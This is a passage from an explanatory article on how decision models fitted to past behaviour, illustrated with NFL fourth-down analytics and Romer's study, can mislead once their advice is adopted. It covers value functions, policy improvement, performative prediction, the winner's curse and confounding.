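# Why forecasts trained on past decisions fail when their advice is followed

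## How a forecast from past games becomes advice

A model trained on records of past decisions estimates what tends to happen in a situation when people act as they did in those records. Organisations use such models to price airline seats, choose treatments for patients or pick plays in a football game. People who follow the advice then act differently from the people in the records, so the model's estimates may stop being true. Economists have argued over a version of this problem since 1976, when Robert Lucas criticised using models fitted to past behaviour to judge new government policies. Machine-learning researchers study it as distribution shift, where the data a model is used on differ from the data it was trained on, and as performative prediction, where using a model changes the outcomes it predicts.

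American football is an unusually clear example. The National Football League (NFL), the main professional league, publishes a record of every play. Its coaches face the same kind of decision several times a game, and analysts have been telling them since the 1970s that they get it wrong.

### One decision on fourth down

In the tenth week of the 2023 season, the New England Patriots trailed the Indianapolis Colts by four points about halfway through the third quarter. The Patriots had the ball 17 yards from the Colts' end zone. It was fourth down, and they needed three yards.

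A football field is 100 yards long, and each team tries to move the ball across the other's goal line for a touchdown. A touchdown is worth six points and earns a kick that almost always adds a seventh. The team with the ball has four attempts, called downs, to advance ten yards. If it succeeds, it starts again with a first down. "Fourth and 3" means that the team has one attempt left and needs three more yards.

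The coach then has three options. The team can "go for it", running an ordinary play to try to gain the yards; if it falls short, the opponent takes over roughly where the play ended. It can attempt a field goal, which is worth three points if the kick goes between two posts. Or it can punt, kicking the ball away so that the opponent has to start farther back. After a touchdown or a field goal, the scoring team kicks off and the other side gets the ball.

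Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2025), in *Analytics, have some humility*, estimated that the Patriots would win 40.8% of the time if they went for it and 39.7% if they tried the field goal. These win estimates slightly favoured going for it, but their separate model of coaches' habits gave an 85% chance that a typical coach would kick. The win estimates came from games that other teams had played, some of them seventeen years earlier.

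### State, action, policy and value

The terms for this calculation come from the theory of Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical way to describe a series of choices whose results depend partly on chance. *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Sandholtz, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes the fourth-down problem in these terms.

A *state* is the set of facts about the situation that the model uses. Sandholtz and colleagues include only which team has the ball, the down, the field position in bands of about ten yards, and the yards to go, which gives 800 possible states at the start of a play. Models of winning also need at least the score and the time left. An *action* is what the coach picks, here going for it, kicking a field goal or punting.

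A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in each state. The *past policy* is the one that decision-makers followed while the data was being collected. It exists as a set of frequencies, such as the 85% chance of a kick in the Patriots' position, rather than as a written rule.

The *value* of a state, written $V(s)$, is the expected final result from that state, given the policies that both teams follow afterwards. The value of a first down at midfield, for example, depends on what the two teams will do next. Most of the difficulties with fourth-down advice come from this dependence.

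Football analysts measure value on two scales. *Win probability* is the chance that the team with the ball wins the game. *Expected points* is the average net number of points that follow from the current game state, counting the opponent's points as negative. Most analysts count points until the next score, some count over a longer stretch of play, and Brill, Yee and colleagues (2024), in *Moving from Machine Learning to Statistics*, count until the end of the drive, which is one team's unbroken series of plays with the ball. Stopping at the end of the drive causes a problem on fourth down, because a failed attempt at midfield and a punt both score zero even though they leave the opponent in very different field positions. For this reason, Powers (2024) warns in a set of lecture notes, *Player Evaluation and In-Game Strategy*, that an expected-points model of single drives cannot be used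 to choose between punting and going for it on fourth and 1 at the 50-yard line.

Win probability is the better target, since teams want to win and points are only a means to that. But it is harder to estimate because nobody can observe it. A viewer sees who won, not that a team had a 41% chance of winning. Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2025) say in *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability* that a model defines win probability, and analysts estimate that model from data.

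### Fitting values to past plays

The simplest way to estimate a state's value is to collect every past play that started in that state and average what happened next. Virgil Carter and Robert Machol did this for expected points in 1971. According to *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for their Investigation* (2023), they used only first-and-10 plays and grouped the field into zones. The method fails when the state includes more detail. Ninety-nine yard lines, four downs and the 1,800 seconds of a half already make more than 700,000 combinations, and most of them never occur in a season. Analysts therefore fit a function that also uses plays from similar states to estimate each state's value.

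Yurko, Ventura and Horowitz (2019), in *nflWAR*, did this for expected points with 304,896 plays from the 2009 to 2016 seasons. For each play they looked ahead to the next score in the same half and gave the play one of seven labels: touchdown, field goal or safety (a rare two-point score for the defence) by either team, or no further score. They then fitted a multinomial logistic regression, a standard method for predicting which of several categories a case falls into. It yields a probability for each label $k$ given the state $s$, and expected points follow by weighting each label by its points:

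$$EP(s)=\sum_k \text{points}(k)\cdot P(k \mid s)$$

On seasons left out of the fit, the model's probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 1.3 percentage points on average. That makes the model a very good description of football as teams played it then.

Win-probability models have the same structure but a cruder label. Brill, Yurko and Wyner used 229,635 first-down plays from 4,101 games between 2006 and 2021. They recorded the score difference, the seconds left, the distance to the end zone, the timeouts remaining, the bookmakers' expected margin and a few other facts for each play, and labeled it 1 if the team with the ball went on to win and 0 if it lost. They fitted a model to this data with XGBoost, a widely used program that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. They also constrained the model so that, other things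 equal, a bigger lead could never lower the estimated chance of winning.

A play early in the first quarter thus gets its label from a result some three hours later, after dozens of decisions by both coaches. The play's row in the data does not include those decisions. A *statistical model*, in the sense used here, predicts final outcomes directly from states and leaves past behaviour implicit in the data. Simulators, by contrast, play out a game step by step and model coaches' behaviour separately. Open-source fourth-down advice uses statistical models, largely because the data and software are free and the models are easy to fit.

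Coaches' past decisions shape the model's estimates. When Yurko and colleagues plotted their probabilities by down, field goals were by far the most likely outcome on fourth down once a team was within 50 yards of the opponent's end zone, because coaches sent out the kicker there. Late in the first half of Super Bowl LII, the championship game of the 2017 season, the Philadelphia Eagles had fourth down one yard from the goal line. The model valued the position at 2.78 points, just under the three points of a field goal. That was a fair summary of what teams in that position had got, mostly by kicking. The Eagles tried for a touchdown instead and scored.

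$V$ reflects a particular mix of teams as well as a particular mix of decisions. Brill, Yee and colleagues show that a regression on plays describes a team drawn at random from all the plays, which is slightly different from the two average teams that analysts usually say their values describe. Clear favourites, which bookmakers expected to win by more than three points, ran 32% of the plays, compared with 26% for clear underdogs, and scored 0.7 points more per drive.

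### From values to a recommendation

With values in hand, the advice takes one more step. For each action, list the states that could come next, weight the value of each by its probability, and add up:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

Here $s$ is the present state, $a$ is the action and $s'$ is a possible next state. $Q(s,a)$ is the average of $V(s')$ over those next states, and the recommended action is the one with the highest $Q$. When $V$ measures expected points, the average also includes any points scored on the play. If the opponent has the ball in $s'$, $V(s')$ is the negative of the opponent's expected points or, when $V$ measures win probability, one minus the opponent's win probability.

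The two factors in the sum come from different data. For the probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, Brill, Yurko and Wyner fitted small models of single plays: 15,472 field-goal attempts for the chance of making a kick, 36,493 punts for where the ball ends up, and third- and fourth-down plays for the chance of gaining the needed yards. For $V(s')$ they used the win-probability model. They simplified in places, for instance by valuing the average landing spot of a punt instead of averaging over all the spots. Their numbers for the Patriots' choice were these:

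| Action | Chance of success | Chance of winning after success | Chance of winning after failure | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go for it | 48% | 49.9% | 32.5% | 40.8% |
| Field goal | 90% | 40.6% | 32.0% | 39.7% |
| Punt | – | – | – | 32.0% |

A made field goal would have cut the deficit to one point and given the Colts the ball after a kickoff. A missed one would have given them the ball on their own 24-yard line. Going for it succeeds only about half the time, but win probability after a success is nine percentage points higher than after a made kick, and after a failure it is no lower than after a missed kick. With these values, going for it gives the better chance of winning if its chance of success exceeds about 41%.

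The margin is thin, and such estimates are uncertain. Another analyst's model, Ben Baldwin's, put the advantage of going for it at 3.6 points on the same play. Both models use the same arithmetic, which the manual for Baldwin's open-source software, *Functions to Calculate Optimal Fourth Down Decisions in the National Football League* (Baldwin, 2026), sets out. It defines the value of going for it as the chance of success times the win probability after success, plus the chance of failure times the win probability after failure. The NFL's *Introducing the Next Gen Stats Decision Guide* describes the league's own version, a tool that shows fans the best decision before the play.

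$V$ depends on the policy that teams follow afterwards. Sandholtz and colleagues mark this policy with a superscript on the value of an action, and they fix it at the league average. Analysts could in principle optimise the later decisions as well, but Sandholtz and colleagues note that, throughout the fourth-down literature, analysts consider one decision at a time to keep the problem tractable. With $\pi$ for the past policy, analysts therefore maximise $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then playing on as teams have in the past.

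The link between the two quantities shows where the old habits enter:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The value of a state is the average of the values of its actions, weighted by how often coaches chose each one. For the Patriots, an 85% chance of a field goal attempt and a 15% chance of going for it give 0.85 × 39.7 + 0.15 × 40.8, or about 39.9%. That is the forecast for a team that behaves as teams usually do, compared with 40.8% for a team that always goes for it here. The difference is small because the two actions nearly tie. But the same averaging also goes into each win probability in the table. If the Colts take over on their own 24, they may well face a fourth down a few plays later, and the 32.0% reflects what past coaches did on fourth downs like that one.

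### Romer's study

The best-known application of this method is David Romer's study of fourth downs in football. Romer, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to test the assumption that firms maximise. Competition should weed out firms that do not, but the decisions of large firms are usually too complicated to check. Fourth-down decisions are simple, the stakes are high, and coaches who lose get fired. His working paper, *It's Fourth Down and What Does the Bellman Equation Say?* (Romer, 2002), took its title from the equation that relates the value of a state to the values of the states after it. *Do Firms Maximize?* (Romer, 2005), a revised version, gives the full analysis.

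Romer used play-by-play accounts of 732 games from the 1998, 1999 and 2000 seasons. He kept only the first quarters, because average points track the chance of winning well early in a game. They are a poor guide late in a game, when a team two points behind wants a field goal far more than a small chance of a touchdown. He reduced the game to 101 situations: a first down on each of the 99 yard lines, and two kinds of kickoff. The value $V_i$ of situation $i$ was the expected long-run difference in points between two evenly matched teams, starting from that situation.

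To estimate the values he used the fact that each one must agree with the values of whatever follows:

$$V_i = E\left[P + B\,V_{\text{next}}\right]$$

$P$ is the net number of points scored before the next situation. $B$ is 1 if the same team has the ball in that next situation and −1 if the other team has it. One can solve for the values by repetition, starting with all 101 set to zero. Each round replaces a situation's value with the average of $P + B\,V_{\text{next}}$ over all the times that situation occurred in the data, using the values from the previous round. The rounds continue until the values settle. Romer instead ran a regression, which he says gives numerically identical results, and he smoothed the values along the field to remove chance bumps from one yard line to the next. The data held 11,112 first-quarter situations.

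A first down on a team's own 1-yard line was worth −1.6 points, meaning that a team there should expect to be outscored. The value reached zero around the team's own 15-yard line and then rose by about a point every 18 yards. Kicking off after scoring reduced a team's expected points by 0.6, so a field goal was worth a net 2.4 points and a touchdown 6.4.

Romer needed the value of each action a team could choose on fourth down. He valued kicks by averaging the results of 2,560 punts and field-goal attempts. Teams went for it only 118 times in the first quarters he studied, which was too few to use, so he instead took 4,733 third-down plays and worked out what each would have led to if it had come on fourth down.

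The clearest case is fourth down on the opponent's 2-yard line. A field goal is almost certain to succeed, and a try for the touchdown works a little under half the time, so a sure three points and a three-in-seven chance of seven points are about equal in immediate points. But after a failed try the opponent has to start from its own 2-yard line, which is worth roughly 1.5 points to the team that just failed. Going for it is therefore worth about 0.45 × 6.4 + 0.55 × 1.5, or 3.7 points, against 2.4 for the kick. Romer estimates that the difference adds about three percentage points to the chance of winning, which is a lot for a single early play, and that the try would be worth making even if it succeeded only 18% of the time. Teams in his sample kicked all nine times they were in this position.

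Across the whole field, the recommendations were more aggressive than any coach of the period. They had a team in its own half going for it with fewer than about four yards to go. Around the opponent's 33-yard line, which is too far out for a reliable field goal and too close for a useful punt, they had it going for it with fewer than ten. Inside the 5, they had it never kicking. Teams kicked on 959 of the 1,068 fourth downs in the sample where the analysis favoured going for it, and they went for it on nine of the 1,604 where the analysis favoured kicking.

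Romer tested two reasons coaches might be right to kick and found support for neither. The first was that safe points might be better for winning, even if they meant fewer points on average. He built 26,718 artificial final scores by pairing first-half scores from games with similar betting odds, and found that seven extra points raised the chance of winning 2.4 times as much as three extra points. That is slightly more than seven-thirds, so caution about points could not justify the kicks. The second was that a failed attempt might demoralise a team, but he found no sign of this in what happened after 636 very bad plays. He also considered what would happen if everyone took his advice, and judged that the effects would probably be small.

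The possible gain was modest because the decision comes up less than once per team in a first quarter. Romer roughly estimated that the gain over whole games would be 2.1 percentage points of win probability, or slightly more than one extra win every three seasons.

Romer could not say why coaches kicked. They, or the fans and owners they answer to, might dislike risking a game on one play, or they might want to win and misjudge how. He pointed out that if coaches prefer safety, they will go on kicking, but if they are making a mistake, better data and formal analysis will gradually change what they do. Sandholtz and colleagues later worked backwards from coaches' choices in the 2014 to 2022 seasons. They found the choices consistent with judging each option by one of its poorer likely results instead of its average, but this finding does not show why coaches were cautious.

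### Advice that departs from its own data

Any such change creates a problem for the models. Romer estimated his values from a league that kicked on nine in ten of the fourth downs where his analysis favoured going for it. A team that follows his advice departs from the policy under which he measured $V$. For example, his value of 1.5 points for pinning an opponent on its own 2-yard line comes from seasons in which teams in their own half almost never went for it, and it holds for as long as that remains true. Teams' habits still differ from the advice. Baldwin's rebuilt model recommends going for it on 48% of the fourth downs in the first nine weeks of the 2026 season, according to the release notes from nflverse, the project that hosts the model. Brill, Yurko and Wyner end their fourth-down paper by noting that if teams follow the recommendations, their behaviour will change and win probability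 will change with it, which statistical models fitted to past results do not take into account.

This can go wrong in several ways. A position can gain or lose value because teams now make different choices after reaching it. The evidence about rarely used options may be thin or come from unusual teams. Opponents may adapt. Analysts who refit a model on newer seasons will be training it on games that its own advice influenced, and an accuracy check may mean something different once people use the forecasts.

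A forecast can be far off and still give the right advice, because the recommendation depends only on which action has the higher $Q$. Suppose that the Patriots' chance of winning after a successful attempt was really 53%, not 49.9%, perhaps because the coach would also use later fourth downs better. Then the model's advice to go for it was right by a wider margin than it seemed. Suppose instead that the chance of winning after a failure was 30%, not 32.5%. This error is smaller, but it lowers the value of going for it to about 39.6%, just below the field goal's 39.7%, so the Patriots should have kicked.

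## How following the advice changes the value of other positions

Suppose one team starts going for it on fourth downs where it used to kick, while opponents play as they always have and every action keeps the same chances. A try with three yards to go works as often as before, and punts travel as far. The values of earlier positions still change. A first down at midfield sometimes leads to a fourth down, so a team that handles the fourth down better gets more out of the first down. The same holds for the second and third downs in between, and for the kickoff before them. Even the other team's possessions lose some value, since many of them end by giving the ball to a team that now does more with it.

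Fourth-down models leave these changes out by construction. Sandholtz and colleagues write the rest of the game as a list of decision rules, one for each remaining play:

$$\pi_{t+1}=\{d_{t+1},d_{t+2},\dots,d_T\}$$

Here $t$ is the current play, $T$ is the last play of the game, and each rule $d$ gives an action for every state. Once the analyst fixes the list of rules, the coach has one choice, and everything after it is chance. Sandholtz and colleagues fix the list at the league average and estimate its effects by counting how often each state followed each other state in nine seasons of play-by-play data, regardless of what the teams chose in between. They count the results of each action separately only for the fourth down under study.

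A model of this kind can recommend going for it on fourth and 3 at midfield, yet calculate the value of a first down ten yards farther back as if the team would punt from midfield as often as the league did. Sandholtz and colleagues describe this way of valuing positions as the universal practice and leave the version that also optimises later decisions to future research.

### An invented game

The changes are easy to calculate in a game much simpler than football. Two equal teams play until one scores, which earns 5 points and ends the game. A team with a normal possession scores 40% of the time and otherwise reaches fourth down. If the team punts, the opponent gets a normal possession. If the team goes for it, it has a 40% chance of reaching a good position, and if it fails, the opponent gets a good position instead. A team in a good position scores 70% of the time and otherwise reaches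 fourth down.

Let $N$, $G$ and $F$ be the values of a normal possession, a good position and a fourth down to the team with the ball. The first two depend on the third:

$$N = 0.4\times 5 + 0.6F, \qquad G = 0.7\times 5 + 0.3F$$

In a league where both teams always punt, a fourth down is worth the negative of the opponent's normal possession. So $F=-N$, which gives $N = 2 - 0.6N$, or $N = 1.25$, and a good position is worth 3.125. An analyst with enough past games would estimate these values correctly and use them to judge the fourth down. Punting is worth −1.25, and going for it is worth 0.4 × 3.125 − 0.6 × 3.125, or −0.625. The analyst advises going for it because it is better by 0.625 points.

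If both teams take the advice, $F$ becomes $0.4G-0.6G$, or $-0.2G$. The equations now give about 3.30 for a good position and 1.60 for a normal possession. A punt therefore gives the opponent a more valuable possession than before, so the margin in favour of going for it grows to 0.94. If only one team takes the advice, a normal possession is worth 1.74 to that team and only 0.96 to the team that still punts, and the first team's margin in favour of going for it shrinks to 0.52.

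The table gives the values for one team, "we", in each case. The margin is the difference in value between going for it and punting on a single fourth down, assuming both teams make their later choices as the row describes.

| Who goes for it | Our normal possession | Going for it | Punting | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.25 | −0.63 | −1.25 | 0.63 |
| Both teams | 1.60 | −0.66 | −1.60 | 0.94 |
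| Only we do | 1.74 | −0.44 | −0.96 | 0.52 |
| Only they do | 0.96 | −0.83 | −1.74 | 0.91 |

The analyst's values are right only in the top row, but the advice is right in all four rows because a team gains by switching whatever its opponent does. The value of its normal possession rises from 1.25 to 1.74 if the opponent punts and from 0.96 to 1.60 if the opponent goes for it.

The old advice is less reliable for closer decisions. Suppose the chance of success on one fourth down differs from the usual 40%. By the old values, going for it is the better choice if that chance is above 30%. The threshold is 32% for a team that is the only one to have adopted the advice, and 26% once both teams have adopted it. At a 31% chance, the old advice is to go for it, which is a mistake for a team that is alone in doing so. At 28%, the old advice is to punt, which is a mistake once both teams go for it.

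### When advice helps although its numbers are wrong

The invented game came out well partly because of a general result from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose actions from experience of their results. It uses a quantity that Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, define as the *advantage* of an action:

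$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$$

The advantage of an action $a$ is what a team gains by taking $a$ once and then returning to its old policy $\pi$, compared with following $\pi$ throughout. In the league where everyone punts, going for it has an advantage of 0.625.

The *policy improvement theorem* concerns a new policy $\pi'$ that picks, in every state, an action whose advantage is zero or more. It says that the new policy is at least as good as the old one from every state:

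$$Q^{\pi}(s,\pi'(s))\ge V^{\pi}(s)\ \text{for all } s\quad\Rightarrow\quad V^{\pi'}(s)\ge V^{\pi}(s)\ \text{for all } s$$

If a team follows the new policy on one fourth down and its old habits afterwards, it loses nothing, by assumption. If it also follows the new policy on the next fourth down, it again loses nothing, because from that point the comparison is still between one new choice and the old habits. Repeating this step until the game ends replaces the whole old policy with the new one without any loss.

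Adding up the gains from all these steps gives the *performance difference formula*:

$$V^{\pi'}(s_0)-V^{\pi}(s_0)=E_{\pi'}\left[\sum_t A^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The left side is the true gain from changing policy, starting from state $s_0$. The right side is the sum of the old advantages of the new choices, averaged over games that teams play under the new policy. The notes *Performance Difference Lemma* derive the formula by the same repetition for processes that go on forever, where a discount factor gives later rewards less weight. They leave the version for games of limited length as an exercise.

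In the invented game, a team that starts with a normal possession and is the only one going for it faces an average of 0.777 fourth downs before somebody scores. Each adds 0.625, so the total gain is 0.486, which matches the rise from 1.25 to 1.74 apart from rounding. The values in this calculation all describe the old league. They become wrong as forecasts once the team changes its play, but the advice is still sound because it depends only on a correct account of what happened under the old policy.

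The predicted size of the gain is less reliable. A team that always punts would face 0.938 fourth downs, and an analyst who multiplied that number by 0.625 would predict a gain of 0.59, when the actual gain is 0.49. The prediction is too high because going for it makes fourth downs rarer in this game, since both success and failure lead to positions from which one of the teams usually scores. Romer used this kind of multiplication to estimate the gain in the NFL. Teams made 0.66 kicks per first quarter that his analysis advised against, and going for it would have gained an average of 0.35 points each time, for a total of 0.23 points. But the 0.66 was counted while teams were still kicking, and it could change if they followed his advice.

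Wrong estimates of the old policy are more serious, because the theorem no longer protects the team. Kakade and Langford give a limit on the damage. If every estimated value is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, a team that always takes the action with the highest estimate can end up worse off than before by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma=0.9$ this is 18 times the largest error. Such a loss is a worst case, in which the errors keep pointing the team the wrong way, but it explains why small errors can matter in a long series of decisions. Kakade and Langford add that a complete switch to a new policy is sure to help only if the new policy chooses a better action in every state.

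Both the theorem and the formula also require the transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$, an action's chances of leading to each next state, to stay the same when the policy changes. Suppose opponents in the invented game prepared for fourth-down tries and cut the success rate from 40% to 25%. A normal possession would then be worth 1.01 to a team that kept following the advice, less than the 1.25 it was worth when the team punted. The advantage in the old data would still be 0.625.

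Recent work on *performative reinforcement learning*, in which the policy in use alters the environment, has to account for that change. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes an error term for transition probabilities that depend on the policy, and the term is zero when they do not. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, states the performance difference formula for a single fixed environment, then uses it to compare policies within the environment that the current policy has produced. That comparison leaves out the reactions that a different policy would itself cause.

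### How advice goes stale

The theorem guarantees an improvement, but not the best policy. Even when transition probabilities are fixed, following one good piece of advice can make another out of date.

Suppose a person must choose between a safe action that yields 1 and a risky one that has a 50% chance of leading to a second state and otherwise yields nothing. In the past, people who reached the second state played it badly and got 0, though better play there would have yielded 3. An analyst who uses past values therefore values the risky action at 0 and advises the safe one. For the second state, the same analyst advises the better play. Each recommendation is correct if everything else stays as it was.

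However, once people are ready to play the second state well, the risky action is worth 0.5 × 3, or 1.5, and the safe action is the wrong choice. Anyone who follows both pieces of advice earns 1, which is no less than people earned before, as the theorem guarantees, but less than the 1.5 they could earn. They also never reach the second state, so they never use what they have learned about it. To find the better plan, the analyst has to recalculate the values under the new policy. Repeating this until nothing changes is a form of dynamic programming.

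A team's willingness to go for it on fourth down also changes the value of its plays on earlier downs. On third down with a long way to go, teams usually pass, since a run will probably fall short and they expect to kick after that. A team that is willing to go for it on fourth and short has more reason to run, because a run that gains most of the distance sets up an easy try. Biro and Walker (2021), in *A Reinforcement Learning Based Approach to Play Calling in Football*, optimised every play together, including those on the opponent's later possessions. In many third-and-long situations their method recommends a run, and it recommends a pass only fairly close to the goal line. One reason they give is that the team often plans to go for it if it can get to fourth and short. Another is that defences expect a pass and leave room for the run. That room might shrink if teams ran more often,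 but Biro and Walker assume it would not, since they keep the outcome probabilities for each type of play fixed.

The same idea appeared much earlier in *Optimal Sequential Decisions and the Content of the Fourth-and-Goal Conference* (Hurley, 1998). Hurley, an operations researcher who also coached at a college, analysed a decision by his own staff near the end of a close game. Coaches in that position often call a time-out on fourth down to choose between a field goal and a touchdown try. Hurley argued that they should decide before first down, because the best sequence of four plays differs from the best sequence of three. A team that waits until fourth down to take the advice has already called three plays for a different plan. A post on the economics site Econlib (2014) predicted that teams that saw the value of going for it would call more conservative plays on the first three downs.

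### Would wider adoption strengthen the advice?

Romer expected his estimated values to shift. He distinguished between partial equilibrium, in which one decision changes while all others stay the same, and general equilibrium, in which everything adjusts. He argued that if both teams followed his recommendations, their offences would do better and having the ball would be worth more everywhere on the field. Going for it would then beat kicking by more than he had estimated, especially far from the opponent's goal line.

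A short calculation supports him. Let every possession gain the same amount $\delta$ in value, and let $p$ be the chance that a fourth-down try succeeds. A punt now costs an extra $\delta$, because it hands over the ball. Going for it keeps the ball with probability $p$ and loses it with probability $1-p$, so its value changes by $p\delta-(1-p)\delta$. The advantage of going for it over punting therefore rises by

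$$p\delta-(1-p)\delta+\delta = 2p\delta$$

which is never negative. The calculation also suggests why the effect should fade near the opponent's goal line. On fourth and goal, the other team gets the ball after a touchdown, a failed try or a field goal, made or missed. All the options lose the same $\delta$, and the comparison stays as it was.

Some possessions will gain more value than others, and Romer's conclusion could be wrong if the position the opponent gets after a failed try gains far more than the rest. If a try has an even chance of success, that position would have to gain more than twice as much as the position after a punt. In the invented game it gains only half as much (0.18 against 0.35), because a team in a good position reaches fourth down half as often.

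Romer was less definite about a team that adopts the advice alone. He saw no evident reason for a large effect on its best choices, but thought his analysis might understate the case for going for it near the team's own goal line, where more fourth downs lie ahead. In the invented game, the margin for such a team instead falls from 0.63 to 0.52. This is because a team that is better on fourth down benefits each time it gets the ball back, which happens more often after a punt than after a failure that leaves the opponent close to scoring. Near a team's own goal line, though, a successful try leaves it with a long way to go. If success in the invented game leads only to a normal possession and comes half the time, the margin for a lone adopter rises slightly, from 0.31 to 0.33. Romer's guess is therefore plausible near a team's own goal line, but it does not apply to the rest of the field.

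He expected these effects to be small because his advice would change relatively few plays. A rough calculation from his counts supports this. The 959 kicks that his analysis advised against came from 11,112 situations, so about 9% of situations led to such a kick before the next situation arose. At 0.35 points each, correcting these kicks would add about 0.03 points to the value of an average situation, not counting effects from further ahead. That is smaller than the standard errors of his values, which were a little under 0.1 over most of the field. By his figure of 2.3 percentage points of win probability per point, the correction is worth less than a tenth of a percentage point, too little to overturn even the Patriots' narrow choice, where going for it led by 1.1 points. Positions that often lead straight to a fourth down would change by more.

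The invented game exaggerates the changes, since its teams reach fourth down on 60% of normal possessions and start out punting every time. Real teams have also adopted the advice gradually. NFL teams went for it 451 times in 2014 and 766 times in 2024, according to Fox Sports' *Why NFL Offenses Are Going For It on Fourth Down* (2025), so the general adoption that Romer imagined has partly happened.

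### The effect on third down

Changes on third down are harder to assess because both teams have a reason to alter their play. Romer pointed out that a team that goes for it more often on fourth down loses less when it is stopped just short on third down. He estimated that in a team's own half, punting is worth about 2.1 points more than giving the opponent the ball on the spot, and going for it on fourth and 1 is worth 2.64 points more. On fourth and 5, punting is still slightly better than going for it. So for a team that follows the advice, falling one yard short instead of five is worth an extra half a point, on top of the four yards of field position.

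The offence will try to exploit this and the defence will try to prevent it. Romer argued that whichever side has more control over the result of a play will come out ahead, and he thought the defence was unlikely to have much more control than the offence. He also thought the payoffs would change too little to matter. As evidence, he compared third and fourth down for a team on its own 30-yard line with 2 yards to go. On third down, if the team will punt after failing, gaining 15 yards instead of none is worth 1.4 times as much as gaining just the 2 yards needed. On fourth down the ratio is 1.2. The same calculation with Romer's values gives about 1.5 for a third down on which the team will go for it again after failing. So a new fourth-down policy changes the third-down ratio by less than the difference between the two downs.

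Adams (2006), in *Estimating the Value of "Going For It" (When No One Does)*, disputed the inference that similar payoffs lead to similar results. Adams modelled each down as a game in which the offence chooses to run or pass and the defence prepares for one or the other. A team that fails on third down then kicks, whereas a team that fails on fourth down gives the opponent the ball on the spot. The extra yards from a pass therefore matter relatively less on fourth down, and both sides change how often they choose each option. Using third-down data and Romer's position values, Adams calculated much lower success rates for fourth down than Romer had assumed. In a team's own half, the rates were so low that the team should generally kick, as coaches did.

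If payoffs can change results that much between downs, a change in fourth-down policy could have a similar effect on third down, but Adams's figures are hard to accept. The model put the chance of success inside a team's own 20-yard line at zero, even with a yard or less to go, and gave slightly negative probabilities at the 15, though success on third down hardly varied along the field. It assumed that every successful pass gained 15 yards and every successful run gained exactly the distance needed. Adams also estimated success rates from real fourth-down attempts and from simulated plays in the video game *Madden NFL 07*, and both broadly agreed with Romer's results. The model also treated all failures on a down alike, so it could not represent the benefit of reaching fourth and 1 instead of fourth and 5, which is the main thing a more aggressive fourth-down policy changes on third down.

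## Too little and unrepresentative data on choices teams rarely made

Fourth-down advice can change a decision only where it differs from what coaches already do, and those are the choices with the fewest recorded results. Romer's analysis favoured going for it on 512 fourth downs in teams' own halves, and the teams did so on seven of them. With five or more yards to go, it favoured going for it 175 times, and teams did so 13 times. Fourth-down attempts are also relatively scarce in larger datasets. Brill and Wyner (2024), in *Fourth Down Conversion Frequencies Are Higher Than You Think*, counted 8,258 attempts between 2006 and 2021, against 106,733 third-down plays.

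Picking the action with the highest estimated value makes this shortage more harmful, because it favours actions whose estimates are too high. Suppose a field goal attempt gives a team a 40% chance of winning, and analysts know this accurately because kicks are common. Going for it also gives 40%, but the few records are equally likely to produce an estimate of 36% or 44%. If the estimate is 36%, the analyst advises a kick and does no harm. If it is 44%, the analyst advises going for it and predicts a gain of four percentage points that does not exist. Every recommendation to go for it is therefore too optimistic, even though the estimates are right on average.

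Statisticians call this the winner's curse. In *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) studied its effect on choosing a policy from a fixed set of records. They found that a method that simply trusts its highest estimates may need data on the value of every possible policy to guarantee a nearly optimal choice. According to a survey of the field, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), over-optimistic estimates lead to policies that "confidently choose poorly supported actions".

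Forecasts can fail even with plenty of data on every action. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example with no random noise, in which past decision-makers assigned treatments of all sizes at random. The true response to treatment follows a bent line, but the analyst fits a straight one. The straight line can match past results almost perfectly on average and still badly overstate the result of the largest treatment, because its errors are concentrated at that end of the range. It also ranks the largest treatment highest, so the resulting advice is to give everyone that treatment.

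Football records have a further flaw, since coaches did not choose at random when to go for it.

### Strong and weak offences

Imagine 200 fourth downs that look identical in the records, half faced by strong offences and half by weak ones. Coaches knew which kind of offence they had, and those with strong offences went for it far more often.

| Offence | Chances | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
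|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 80 | 48 | 60% |
| Weak | 100 | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| All | 200 | 100 | 56 | 56% |

The recorded success rate is 56%. If every team had attempted every chance, the strong offences would have succeeded 60 times and the weak ones 40 times, a rate of 50%. Coaches chose to kick on 20 chances with strong offences and 80 with weak ones. If they had attempted those chances instead, the strong offences would have succeeded 12 times and the weak ones 32 times, a rate of 44%.

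An analyst who wants to know whether those coaches should have gone for it needs the 44%. If going for it is the better choice when it works more than 48% of the time, the recorded 56% would make all 100 kicks look like mistakes, although 80 were correct.

This is *confounding*, because the strength of the offence affects both the coach's choice and the result. More games do not help, because a thousand seasons of the same habits would still give 56%. An analyst can correct the figure by reweighting the records if they show which offences were strong, but otherwise has no sign that anything is wrong.

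The recorded success rate also depends on coaches' past decisions. Suppose coaches of weak offences take the advice and attempt 60 of their 100 chances instead of 20. They succeed on 24, so the overall success rate falls five points to 51% (72 of 140 attempts), even though no offence has got worse and no defence has adapted.

### Third downs as a substitute

Third-down plays avoid most of this selection, because a team on third down nearly always runs an ordinary play whether or not it likes its chances. Romer used them in place of his few fourth-down attempts. Because they are only a substitute, he checked his estimates against real fourth-down attempts. To get enough, he collected 1,338 attempts from whole games, leaving out overtime and the last two minutes of each half, when teams are often desperate. For each attempt, he compared the resulting points, including the value of the field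 position, with the prediction from his third-down data.

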